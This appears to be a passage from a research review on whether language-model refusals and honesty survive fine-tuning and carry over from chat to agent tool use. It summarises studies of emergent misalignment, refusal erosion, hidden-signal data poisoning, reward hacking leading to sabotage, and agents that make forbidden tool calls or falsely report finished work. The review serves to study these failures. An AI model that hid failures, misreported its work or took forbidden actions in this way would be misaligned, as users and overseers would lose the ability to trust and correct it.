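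The Gemma columns give a reason to doubt that a developer's safety score will hold after further training. Two models with nearly the same score went through the same harmless training, and one ended up at 23.4% and the other at 2.0%. This doesn't show that Gemma models are more robust in general, because a slightly earlier Gemma declined most in the comparison by Taraghi and colleagues. How well refusals hold up seems to depend on the combination of model version, data and training method.

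The first-words account is probably incomplete. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal vectors indicate more and more clearly that a reply is harmful as the reply goes on, even while the model keeps writing it. This suggests that the model still recognises harm deep into a reply, but that the recognition has little effect there on which word comes next. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other possible explanations, including that safety depends on a small share of the weights, that models tend to revert towards what they learned in pre-training, which was much larger than their safety training, and that the effect of fine-tuning depends on how closely the new data resemble the safety data. These explanations could all be true at once.

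### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to refusal. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they named emergent misalignment and first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not requested and the answer did not mention. When they then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as claims that AI should enslave humans, compared with none from the original model. The figure for GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

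This differs from the loss of refusals. The models trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests, whereas models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. A tester who measured only refusal rates would have found little wrong with the insecure-code models. Training on secure code did not cause broad misalignment, and apparently neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues inferred from this that the intent the answers seem to imply matters more than the code itself.

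A careful company can still end up with a few bad examples in a large training set by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With a system prompt that asked for answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching example, which had seemed harmless, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question had a similar classroom framing.

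All of these models would have passed a test with plain questions. The tester would need to know what was in the training data to choose a prompt that reveals the problem, and a buyer usually doesn't know. But further training on harmless conversations helped a great deal. After training on 10,000 of them, a GPT-4o model previously trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time even with the Python prompt.

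Nobody has settled why narrow training spreads like this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted a model's alignment scores after fine-tuning from the vectors that the evaluation questions had produced in it beforehand. This gives the model view some support, because the original weights partly determine where the damage will appear. However, those vectors are very different from a published safety score. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that a single score for the fine-tuned model cannot separate the effects of the training from what was already there, so it measures the change in eight behaviours and uses a matched harmless dataset as a control.

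### Training a model to act

Companies that build agents often fine-tune a model on records of successfully completed tasks. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) did this with harmless web and programming tasks in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, then gave the agents harmful tasks.

| Model and kind of task | Harmless tasks completed, before and after | Harmful tasks completed, before and after | Harmful tasks refused, before and after |
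|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |

All five models completed more harmful tasks after training, but not all for the same reason. Llama and Gemini refused much less. Qwen refused more often than before, which would have made it look safer if only refusals were measured, but it completed four times as many harmful tasks. The share of harmful tasks it neither refused nor completed fell from about 83% to about 30%, so it had mostly been failing at these tasks before training and then learned to carry them out.

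Putting "I can't" at the start of the Llama agent's replies made it refuse every harmful web task, as the first-words account predicts, but its success on harmless web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. In programming, the same opening raised refusals only from 2.6% to 11.1%. Hahm and colleagues therefore search automatically for better openings. They report that these raised refusals by an average of 68.3 points on the web and 44.6 in programming, and lowered performance by 1.8 points.

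Further fine-tuning can weaken safety training in larger models too. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), harmless tool-use training raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of leaking information in a test scenario from 4.6% to 15.5%. Training data that included harmful actions raised it to about 24%, and filtering those data made no meaningful difference.

The clearest evidence on the other side also concerns agents. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected helpfulness training to undo safety training in four open models, and it mostly didn't. The test used legitimate but risky requests, such as freeing space on a nearly full disk, where the danger is that the agent deletes something important. Plaut defines persistence as

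(safety after both trainings − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

If the three safety scores were 2.26, 1.0 and 2.5, in that order, persistence would be (2.26 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0), or 84%, the figure Plaut found.

Two differences make this result hard to compare directly with the other studies. First, the models did badly on the test before Plaut trained them, despite their developers' safety training, so what persisted was Plaut's own safety training on closely related tasks. Second, Plaut used direct preference optimization, which penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, and in the second round that starting point was the safe model. Taraghi and colleagues likewise found that safety varied much less under this method than under ordinary fine-tuning. Plaut presents the result as a new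 line of inquiry and not as a contradiction of the work on chat models, but it does show that safety training can survive further fine-tuning.

### How far the damage can be limited

The simplest remedy is to mix refusals of harmful requests into the customer's data. In the 2023 experiments reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250 safety examples to the data lowered that rate to 21.8%, and adding 500 lowered it to 19.7%, but with 1,000 it was 22.1%. Even the best of these results reversed less than half of the increase.

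Changing the training method has worked better. When Llama-2 was fine-tuned on dialogue summaries, protecting the first tokens removed about nine-tenths of the increase. Developers can also prepare a model for later fine-tuning before they release it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. The model then continued a harmful five-token opening 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. It also lost less of its safety when it was later fine-tuned on harmless data, though harmful data could still undo much of the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppresses unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training does.

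*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reduced emergent misalignment by blocking a particular set of directions in the model's internal vectors throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. To use this method, a developer must first find the right directions, and a customer must agree to train this way.

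Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service can impose such measures and test the result. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Dolly and Alpaca through OpenAI's service, it became safer on average than the original, whereas the open models became less safe. The service's log recorded a check against OpenAI's usage policies before the new model became available. That check may not explain the improvement, since outsiders cannot see what else the service does. The service also did not prevent every loss of safety. After fine-tuning, the GPT-4o-mini agent in the table above completed 12 percentage points more of the harmful programming tasks, while its refusal rate barely changed.

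Screening the training data is less promising than testing the finished model. Harmless data pass any screen, and some data are harmful in ways that no reader could spot. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, removed those with sinister associations such as 666, and found that training on the rest could still make another model misaligned. A provider can catch this only by testing the finished model. When a customer fine-tunes downloaded weights, only the customer is in a position to run that test.

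## Does refusing in text carry over to actions?

Companies usually turn a chat model into an agent by adding tools, without changing its weights. If refusal is a disposition of the model, a model that refuses to reveal a stranger's medical record in a chat should also refuse when it has a tool that can fetch the record.

AgentHarm, a 2024 set of harmful tasks, was an early test of how agents handle such requests. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains how AgentHarm is scored. A judge model uses a rubric for each task to score, from 0 to 1, how much of the task the agent carried out. A separate check looks for a refusal in any of the agent's messages. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) notes that if an agent refuses halfway through a task, the run counts as a refusal but can still earn credit for the completed steps. The two totals therefore do not show how often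 an agent refuses in text but still does the harm. If an agent refuses in 40% of runs and does the harm in 50%, it could do both in anywhere from 0% to 40% of runs.

### Refusals and forbidden calls in the same run

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured this overlap directly. In February 2026 they set up six leading models as assistants in six fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each assistant had four or five mock tools. In each field, they sent seven requests meant to obtain protected data. Most used a trick, such as posing as a senior official, but one was a plain request. The system prompt was neutral, told the model to check that each action was authorized, or encouraged it to use tools freely. A program checked every tool call against a list of forbidden ones. The table gives the percentage of runs without a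 forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Prompt encouraging tool use | Neutral prompt, only runs with a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 11 |

Changing the system prompt shifted these rates by 21 points (Claude) to 57 points (GPT-5.2). DeepSeek did better when the prompt encouraged tool use, but mainly because it then used tools less. The share of its runs with no tool calls rose from 7% to 35%.

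With the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs, and Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that its lead comes mainly from avoiding tools. That may be too harsh, because the requests were for forbidden data and a model that successfully refused would also make no call. The last column leaves out the runs with no call. A model that avoids tools in general would also avoid them on legitimate requests, so a tester needs to compare how often it makes no call on forbidden and legitimate requests.

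A run counts as a gap between words and actions if the model made a forbidden call but its final message refused the request and revealed no personal data. Even with the safety prompt, this happened in 219 runs (about 5%), and at least once with every model. With the prompt encouraging tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%), all of which a company monitoring only the text would have counted as safe.

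Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound, because an agent may look up a record and then decline to pass it on in its final message. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that the lookup is already a violation. Making a payment or deleting something is clearly a violation even if the agent then refuses in text, but this is more debatable for a lookup whose result the agent doesn't pass on.

The models had tools in every run, so the study cannot show whether they would have refused the same requests in an ordinary chat. Some later papers nevertheless describe it as making that comparison.

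### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, did compare tools with chat. (This is a different Gupta from the one in the chest X-ray study.) They wrote 2,304 prompts, half of them harmful, about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three matched versions: a chat without tools, an ordinary request with tools, and a request with tools that put pressure on the model. This gave 384 harmful requests in three versions each, which they tried on five open models. Their main measure is conditioned divergence:

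conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools / all requests refused in chat

Conditioned divergence counts only requests that the model refused in chat, so a model cannot get a high score just by refusing rarely. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat (75.3%). With tools and ordinary wording, about 150 of those 289 led to an unsafe call, which gives a conditioned divergence of 51.9%.

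For comparison, Qwen made unsafe calls for about 62% of the requests it had not refused in chat (59 of 95). This figure comes from the published rates, which give about 209 unsafe calls in all, minus those for requests it had refused.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
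| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A model's refusals in chat partly predict what it will do with tools. All five models made fewer unsafe calls on requests they had refused in chat. Llama's rate fell by about half, but Qwen's fell only from 62% to 52%. The two models refused almost equally often in chat, so a buyer who had seen only those scores could not have known that Qwen would make many more unsafe calls than Llama.

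Command R's figures are low partly because it uses tools so little. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called one on only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

### Does the wording explain the difference?

Only the tool versions of these prompts name the tools, so the two versions differ in wording as well as in tool access. Some of the rules for flagging unsafe calls match keywords such as "bypass", which a model might copy from the user's request. The rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless requests, but those would seldom contain such words. Gupta and colleagues also scored the calls without executing them. In one published transcript, Llama entered the text "client_id" where a client's number should go, and a real database would probably have returned nothing.

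In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) kept the text of each AgentHarm request the same and moved from chat to tool use in steps, changing only the surrounding instructions and tools. The table gives the refusal rates of eight open models on harmful requests.

| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, model told to answer in words | Model told to call a tool |
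|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |

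Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference. Refusals fell in all eight models once the tools were visible, even though the instructions said to answer in words, so different wording of the requests cannot fully explain the fall. The scoring might account for part of it. A judge model scored the answers in the two conditions without tools, while a program checked for relevant tool calls in the two conditions with tools. This could bias the result in either direction, because the program would miss a harmful answer written without a tool call but might count a harmless first step, such as a search, as compliance.

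The rank correlation between the first and last columns is only about 0.24, although the model view predicts that models should at least keep their rank order. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B are almost level in chat but 58 points apart when told to call a tool. Most of these models refuse nearly all of AgentHarm's requests in chat, so its tasks are now more useful for comparing models with tools than without them.

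### What happens inside the model

One possible explanation is that tools weaken an internal signal that normally leads to refusal. To test this, Gupta and colleagues found the direction u that leads from a model's average vector for harmless chat requests to its average for harmful ones, much as Karvonen and Marks did for race. The strength of the signal is then

a = u · v

where v is the model's vector just before it starts to write. In four of the five models, a was lower on average when tools were available. A low a also predicted unsafe calls, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86, where 0.5 would be chance.

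A signal can predict an unsafe call without causing it, so the researchers also raised the signal (a) to its value in the matching chat. If the weaker signal fully explained the unsafe calls, this should have eliminated almost all of them. It eliminated 90% in Gemma but only 13% to 34% in the other four models, mostly because the model made no call at all. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. Refusal may also depend on other directions or layers, which this experiment did not change.

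The strongest signal that still let Qwen write coherently reduced its unsafe tool calls from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but it also reduced its tool use on harmless requests from 66% to 48%.

Rodríguez and colleagues found that the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present. A direction learned from chats separated the two with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.91. But a request had to look more harmful before a model refused it. The difference was largest for the requests that looked least harmful to the model, which are presumably those a small change can switch from refusal to compliance.

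### Image-reading models and growing contexts

Giving a model tools can weaken its refusals even when the tools cannot do anything dangerous. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that read images on harmful requests, such as a photograph of a pickpocket with a question asking how to do this. The models could zoom in, label objects, read text in the image or run code on it. The researchers judged only the written answers.

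All 11 models refused less often with tools on each of three benchmarks. The rate of failing to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points, ranging from 2.3 for GPT-5.4 (14.6% to 16.8%, with the difference calculated before rounding) to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 20.8% to 25.5%. The increase was larger for Gemini 3 Flash when it used Google's own image tools, from 33.1% to 48.2%. A shorter prompt gave nearly the same effect for the five proprietary models, which suggests that the instructions were not the main cause.

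Takehi and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the original request has less influence on the model as tool results fill the context. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures became more common with each extra tool call. This is limited evidence, because a model that decides to refuse at once has no reason to call a tool. In a better test, repeating the request and the image just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by an average of 7.6%. The content of the tool results seems to matter little, since a fake zoom tool that returned the original image led to almost the same failure rate as a real one (34.2% and 34.0%).

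The other explanation is that the model's attention shifts from safety to reporting what the tools found. When a model refused both with and without tools, 52.3% of the refusals with tools began by describing the image, compared with about 19% of those without. But all of these answers were refusals, so the comparison shows that models refuse differently with tools, not that this difference makes them fail to refuse.

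### Retrieved documents

A web page adds to the context and can also supply information that a model would otherwise withhold. *SciHazard* (2026) tested models on dangerous scientific questions. DeepSeek-R1 rejected 53.7% of them by itself and 12.1% when it ran inside WebThinker, a scaffold for web research. Such a scaffold also changes the instructions and the number of steps, so the retrieved pages may not have caused the whole drop.

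In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested whether seven small open models would fetch a web page to help with a harmful request. They gave the models 296 such requests, each with the address of a relevant page. When a model fetched the page, its answer was harmful 74.5% of the time on average. The page did not necessarily make the answer harmful, because a model willing to fetch it may have been willing to answer anyway. The same researchers had earlier reported that relevant pages can weaken safeguards even without hidden instructions. In 33.6% of the harmful fetches, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn.

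Looking only at tool calls can also be misleading. The overall rate of harmful answers is

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm, given a call) + P(no call) × P(harm, given no call)

Mistral 7B fetched the page for 7.8% of the requests, and every answer it gave after fetching was harmful. It also answered 64.5% of the remaining requests harmfully from memory. Its overall rate of harmful answers was therefore about 67% (0.078 × 1.00 + 0.922 × 0.645), but a tester who counted only harm that followed a tool call would have reported 8%.

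### System prompts and the option to refuse

Deployers can change an agent's safety a great deal through the system prompt. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, a safety prompt reduced conditioned divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested models as email assistants that decide whether to follow a link. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of phishing emails when the prompt put security first, but 97% when it stressed efficiency.

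An assistant can let few phishing emails through by blocking too much, so Litvak also looked for prompts that caused few false alarms. With the best prompt, the assistant caught 93.7% of phishing emails and wrongly blocked 3.8% of legitimate ones. The successful prompts relied heavily on checking whether the sender's address and the link used the same domain, which was true of 98.4% of the legitimate emails in the test. An attacker can register a domain and use it for both, and against such emails the detection rate fell by up to half. So a deployer can tune a system prompt to score well on a test and still be vulnerable to an obvious attack.

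The scaffold also determines whether the agent has an option to refuse. According to *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused no harmful tasks when they ran as agents without a separate safety check or a refusal action. Adding both raised their refusal rates above 90%. Some of that increase may simply be due to the agents now having a recognised way to refuse, but GPT-4o's harm score also fell from 0.31 to 0.07.

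### Safety training that stays in chat

Developers may cause part of the gap by doing most of their safety training in conversations. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training, which is known as reward hacking. The model then began to misbehave more widely, for example by trying to sabotage code. After standard safety training with chat-style prompts, it looked aligned in chat-style tests but remained misaligned in agent tasks. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the training had fixed the model. Making the safety training more varied was one of the remedies that worked.

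Training in chat can carry over to actions, though. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned their seven models on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless conversations, none of which involved tools. The rate of harmful fetches dropped by 61.5 points for Mistral Nemo, 54.8 for Hermes 3 and 19.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, and all three still fetched pages for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. Of the other four models, two stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, one produced garbled tool calls, and one became safer but also fetched pages for fewer harmless requests. They fine-tuned each model only once, so another run might turn out differently.

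### Newer models

Most of the matched comparisons used small or fairly old models. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer ones in November 2026, on tasks with no harmful request. In one task, a colleague's email asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page shows that the session is in a 40 °C hot tub, and another shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Each task has a harmless version, here with water at 32 °C, to check that the agent can do the work. In another version, the user states the danger in the instructions.

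| Model | Harm done when the danger is only on screen | Harm done when the user states it | Harmless twin completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.8% | 3.4% | 97.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 44.9% | 6.4% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.8 Max, high effort | 47.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high effort | 51.9% | 2.1% | 98.0% |

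Several of these models still carry out harmful tasks that they say to stop when asked. When Zhou and colleagues showed models the relevant pages and asked whether to proceed, those that reasoned before answering said to stop in 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks. As agents, the same models carried out 18% to 51% of the harms, and in 81% to 89% of those cases they had said to stop when asked. A system prompt instruction to check the screen for dangers lowered the rate at which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash carried out harms from 50.0% to 28.3%, but stating the danger lowered it far more.

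Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol almost never did the harm, so giving a model tools doesn't inevitably create the gap. But they were safe partly because they did less. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped without finishing 20.9% of the harmless tasks. At high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol did the harm in only 0.2% of runs, but in 93% of runs it repeated itself until it reached the step limit. Also, these tasks test caution during legitimate work, and a model that does well on them could still comply with an openly harmful request once it has tools. The closest comparison for leading proprietary models is the image study, in which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed to refuse 2 to 5 points more often with tools.

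The models that did the harm often seem to have noticed the danger, judging by their written reasoning. In at least 81% of its harmful runs, a later build of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote down the conflict before confirming the booking. It then usually reported success without mentioning the danger, which is a problem of honesty as well as safety.

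## Does honesty in conversation carry over to honesty in tasks?

A direct test would give one model the same fact and the same reason to misstate it, once in a chat and once in a task with tools. Researchers have compared refusal this way, but nobody seems to have published a matched comparison for honesty. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) warns against assuming that a model's answers about a situation match what an agent built on it would do there. People's answers don't reliably match their conduct either; for example, someone who expects to act heroically in a kidnapping may not do so in a real one.

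The closest evidence comes from system cards, the reports on testing that developers publish with new models. They at least include separate tests of the same model's honesty in conversation and in tasks.

### One model, several tests of honesty

The best-known test of honesty in conversation is MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge). A tester asks the model a neutral question to learn what it believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else. If the second statement contradicts the first, the model counts as dishonest.

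Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model scored lower on MASK than the other Claude models since Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also ran an audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, based on about 2,100 scenarios. In the sessions that were agent tasks with real tools, Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than earlier models did, though someone who had seen only the MASK scores would probably have expected the opposite.

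The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of falsehood. The MASK score fell because Mythos 5.1 more often obeyed system prompts that told it to make false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. Its written reasoning described the claim as false and the request as "low-harm". Nobody tells an agent to report unfinished work as finished, so a model could become both more obedient and more careful about its own work.

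Measured honesty within tasks also depends on what the tester counts, because an agent can omit where a solution came from without stating anything false. Anthropic gave its models programming problems whose solution was already in the files, for instance in leftover build output. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used such a solution without telling the user. But in training environments that earlier models had also used, a classifier flagged only 0.18% of episodes for final reports that clearly contradicted the work done.

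In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Mythos 5 gave figures for several models on three conversational tests. Higher is more honest.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not pretend to have run a tool it lacks | 85% | 89% | 95% | 87% |
| Does not invent a missing attachment or earlier message | 94% | 92% | 91% | 82% |
| Admits to being an AI despite strict orders to play a human | 71% | 48% | 59% | 58% |

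The first two tests have 500 prompts each, so gaps of two or three points could be chance. Mythos Preview did 10 points worse than Opus 4.8 on missing tools, which is too large a gap to be chance. But it did at least as well as Opus 4.8 on missing attachments and 12 points better on admitting to being an AI. The models' ranking therefore changes between tests of honesty even when no agent is involved.

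For Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, though, the chat and coding results agree. Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos 5 on MASK, and slightly better when Anthropic showed each model a record of failed coding work and asked for a summary. Many earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. The records came from older training runs, not the models' own work, so the test measures how models describe a failure they are shown more than how they behave after causing one.

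*Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 image-reading models with how often each won a social game as the impostor, a player who has to deceive the others. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on MASK and won about as often as the average model, although the researchers had expected honest models to win less. But the rules of the game call for deception, so the win rate measures skill at deceiving and is weak evidence about how honest a model is.

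### Comparing a statement with a belief

MASK has over 1,500 examples, and *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in it. In one, the system prompt gives the model a fact privately and encourages it to tell the user something else, as in the kettle example near the start of this report. In another, the model has already stated a falsehood and can either repeat it or take it back.

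*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) writes the score as follows. Let bᵢ be the belief that the model expressed on item i and sᵢ its statement under pressure. Then

H = number of items with sᵢ = bᵢ / number of items where both sᵢ and bᵢ are clear.

A separate score covers accuracy. Larger open-source models tended to be more accurate in these tests but were not consistently more honest.

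A model's MASK score depends on whether the denominator includes questions the model evades. Suppose that out of 100 items a model tells the truth on 40, lies on 40 and evades 20. The formula, which leaves out evasions, gives 50%. Anthropic reports the share of prompts on which a model does not contradict its belief, which, taken literally, gives 60%. MASK scores from different laboratories may therefore not be comparable.

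MASK can also miss lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that MASK checks one proposition per item, while models often mislead about something else in the same answer. This matters less when comparing models than when deciding whether a particular answer is deceptive.

A model's score can change a lot even when its weights and the test stay the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2% by shifting the model's activations as it generated text.

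The choice of items can also change which of two models appears more deceptive. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to look for deception in answers to two benchmarks, given under a neutral instruction to find the right answer. On items from MASK, the judge flagged 27% of Qwen3-32B's answers and 22% of GLM-4.7-Flash's. On DeceptionBench, which has scenarios with conflicting motives, it flagged 47% of Qwen's and 57% of GLM's. Since two plain-text benchmarks can differ this much, a difference between a chat benchmark and an agent benchmark need not come from the tools.

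### Agents that hide a failure

An agent's honesty usually shows in its report on its work, which the user may have no other way to check. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 everyday tasks in which something had gone wrong, such as a broken tool or a missing document. They define deception by comparing the agent's final report R with the full record τ of what it did. Let Φ be 1 for success at the goal g and 0 for failure. The agent deceives its user if

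Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g),

which means that the report indicates success and the record shows failure.

In the simplest tasks, the agent had to answer a question from a file that none of its tools could open. GPT-4.1 hid the failure in 27.5% of runs and Kimi-K2 in 97.5%, with the other nine models in between. The rates were higher when the file opened but did not contain the answer. In another group of tasks, the researchers put a readable file with a similar name in the same folder, and GLM-4.5 answered from it without saying so in 90% of runs. Some agents that could not download a document wrote one and presented it as the download. Agents that disclosed a guess or a simulation counted as honest.

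Telling the agents to be honest reduced these rates only a little, while strict answer formats raised them. An agent that may reply only with a letter from A to D cannot report a broken tool. A tester could add a fifth option for "I could not open the file", much as allowing ties in the résumé comparisons removed an apparent bias.

An agent can score higher by hiding a problem. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tested nine models under pressure, gives an example in which the run with the misleading report earned the higher score for completing the task. It therefore scores misleading reports separately from failures. In *DecepEval* (2026), each of 1,532 cases has a neutral version and a version with an added reason to deceive, such as an incentive or a conflict of interest. Nine models deceived more often when given the added reason, including those that had rarely deceived in the neutral version.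 A model's honesty in routine work is therefore weak evidence that it will be honest under pressure.

False reports are also common outside constructed tests. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). This rate is hard to compare with the 0.18% from Anthropic's classifier, because the agents and tasks were different and the classifier flags only clear-cut cases.

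### Mistakes and lies

One objection to all these studies of work reports is that a false report may be an honest mistake. A language model has seen many texts in which someone opens a file and then describes its contents, and it might continue that pattern without taking the error message into account. Guo and colleagues' definition does not separate mistakes from lies, because it compares the report with the record without considering what the model believed.

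*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) counted false claims of completed work and confirmed 17 for a Claude Opus model and 55 for a Claude Sonnet model. About half of Sonnet's were milder overclaims, typically that all checks had passed when the agent's own numbers were already below the pass mark. To make such a claim by mistake, the agent would have had to overlook those numbers, but having them available doesn't prove that the model used them.

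*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models on 112 customer service cases. A neutral question first confirmed that the model knew what a customer was owed. The model then got a reason to deny it, such as a company that would prefer not to pay. Models deceived customers without any instruction to lie, at rates that varied substantially between model families. Ignorance cannot explain those lies, but the models told them in conversations with customers, not in reports on work.

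A tester could check work reports by copying the run just before the final message and asking the copy, in neutral words, whether the file had opened. Suppose 100 runs end in a false report of success, and 80 of the copies answer that the file did not open. Those 80 reports contradict what the model appeared to believe, while the other 20, whose copies answer that the file did open, are better described as errors. This applies MASK's method to an agent, and it would also allow the missing comparison with chat.

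Existing evidence suggests that many of the reports would be dishonest. In another of Anthropic's tests for the June system card, models came across leaked information they were not supposed to use. They admitted it in the vast majority of cases when asked in a follow-up message. All the Claude models mentioned it less often on their own if the system prompt called using it "cheating". Mythos 5 failed to report the leak in about 25% of episodes even when the system prompt told it to. A follow-up question might make a model notice something it had overlooked, but that would not explain why the word "cheating" made models less open.

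Another approach is to ask a model how likely its answer is to be true. The model should report high belief in an honest mistake and low belief in a lie. When nobody had asked for a falsehood, Asad and colleagues used these reports to separate deceptive answers from others with an AUC of up to 0.89. They also asked models how firmly they could defend each answer, and the models often rated this higher than the chance that the answer was true. The method can fail, though, as some models that had learned to give false answers after a hidden trigger reported high belief in those answers.

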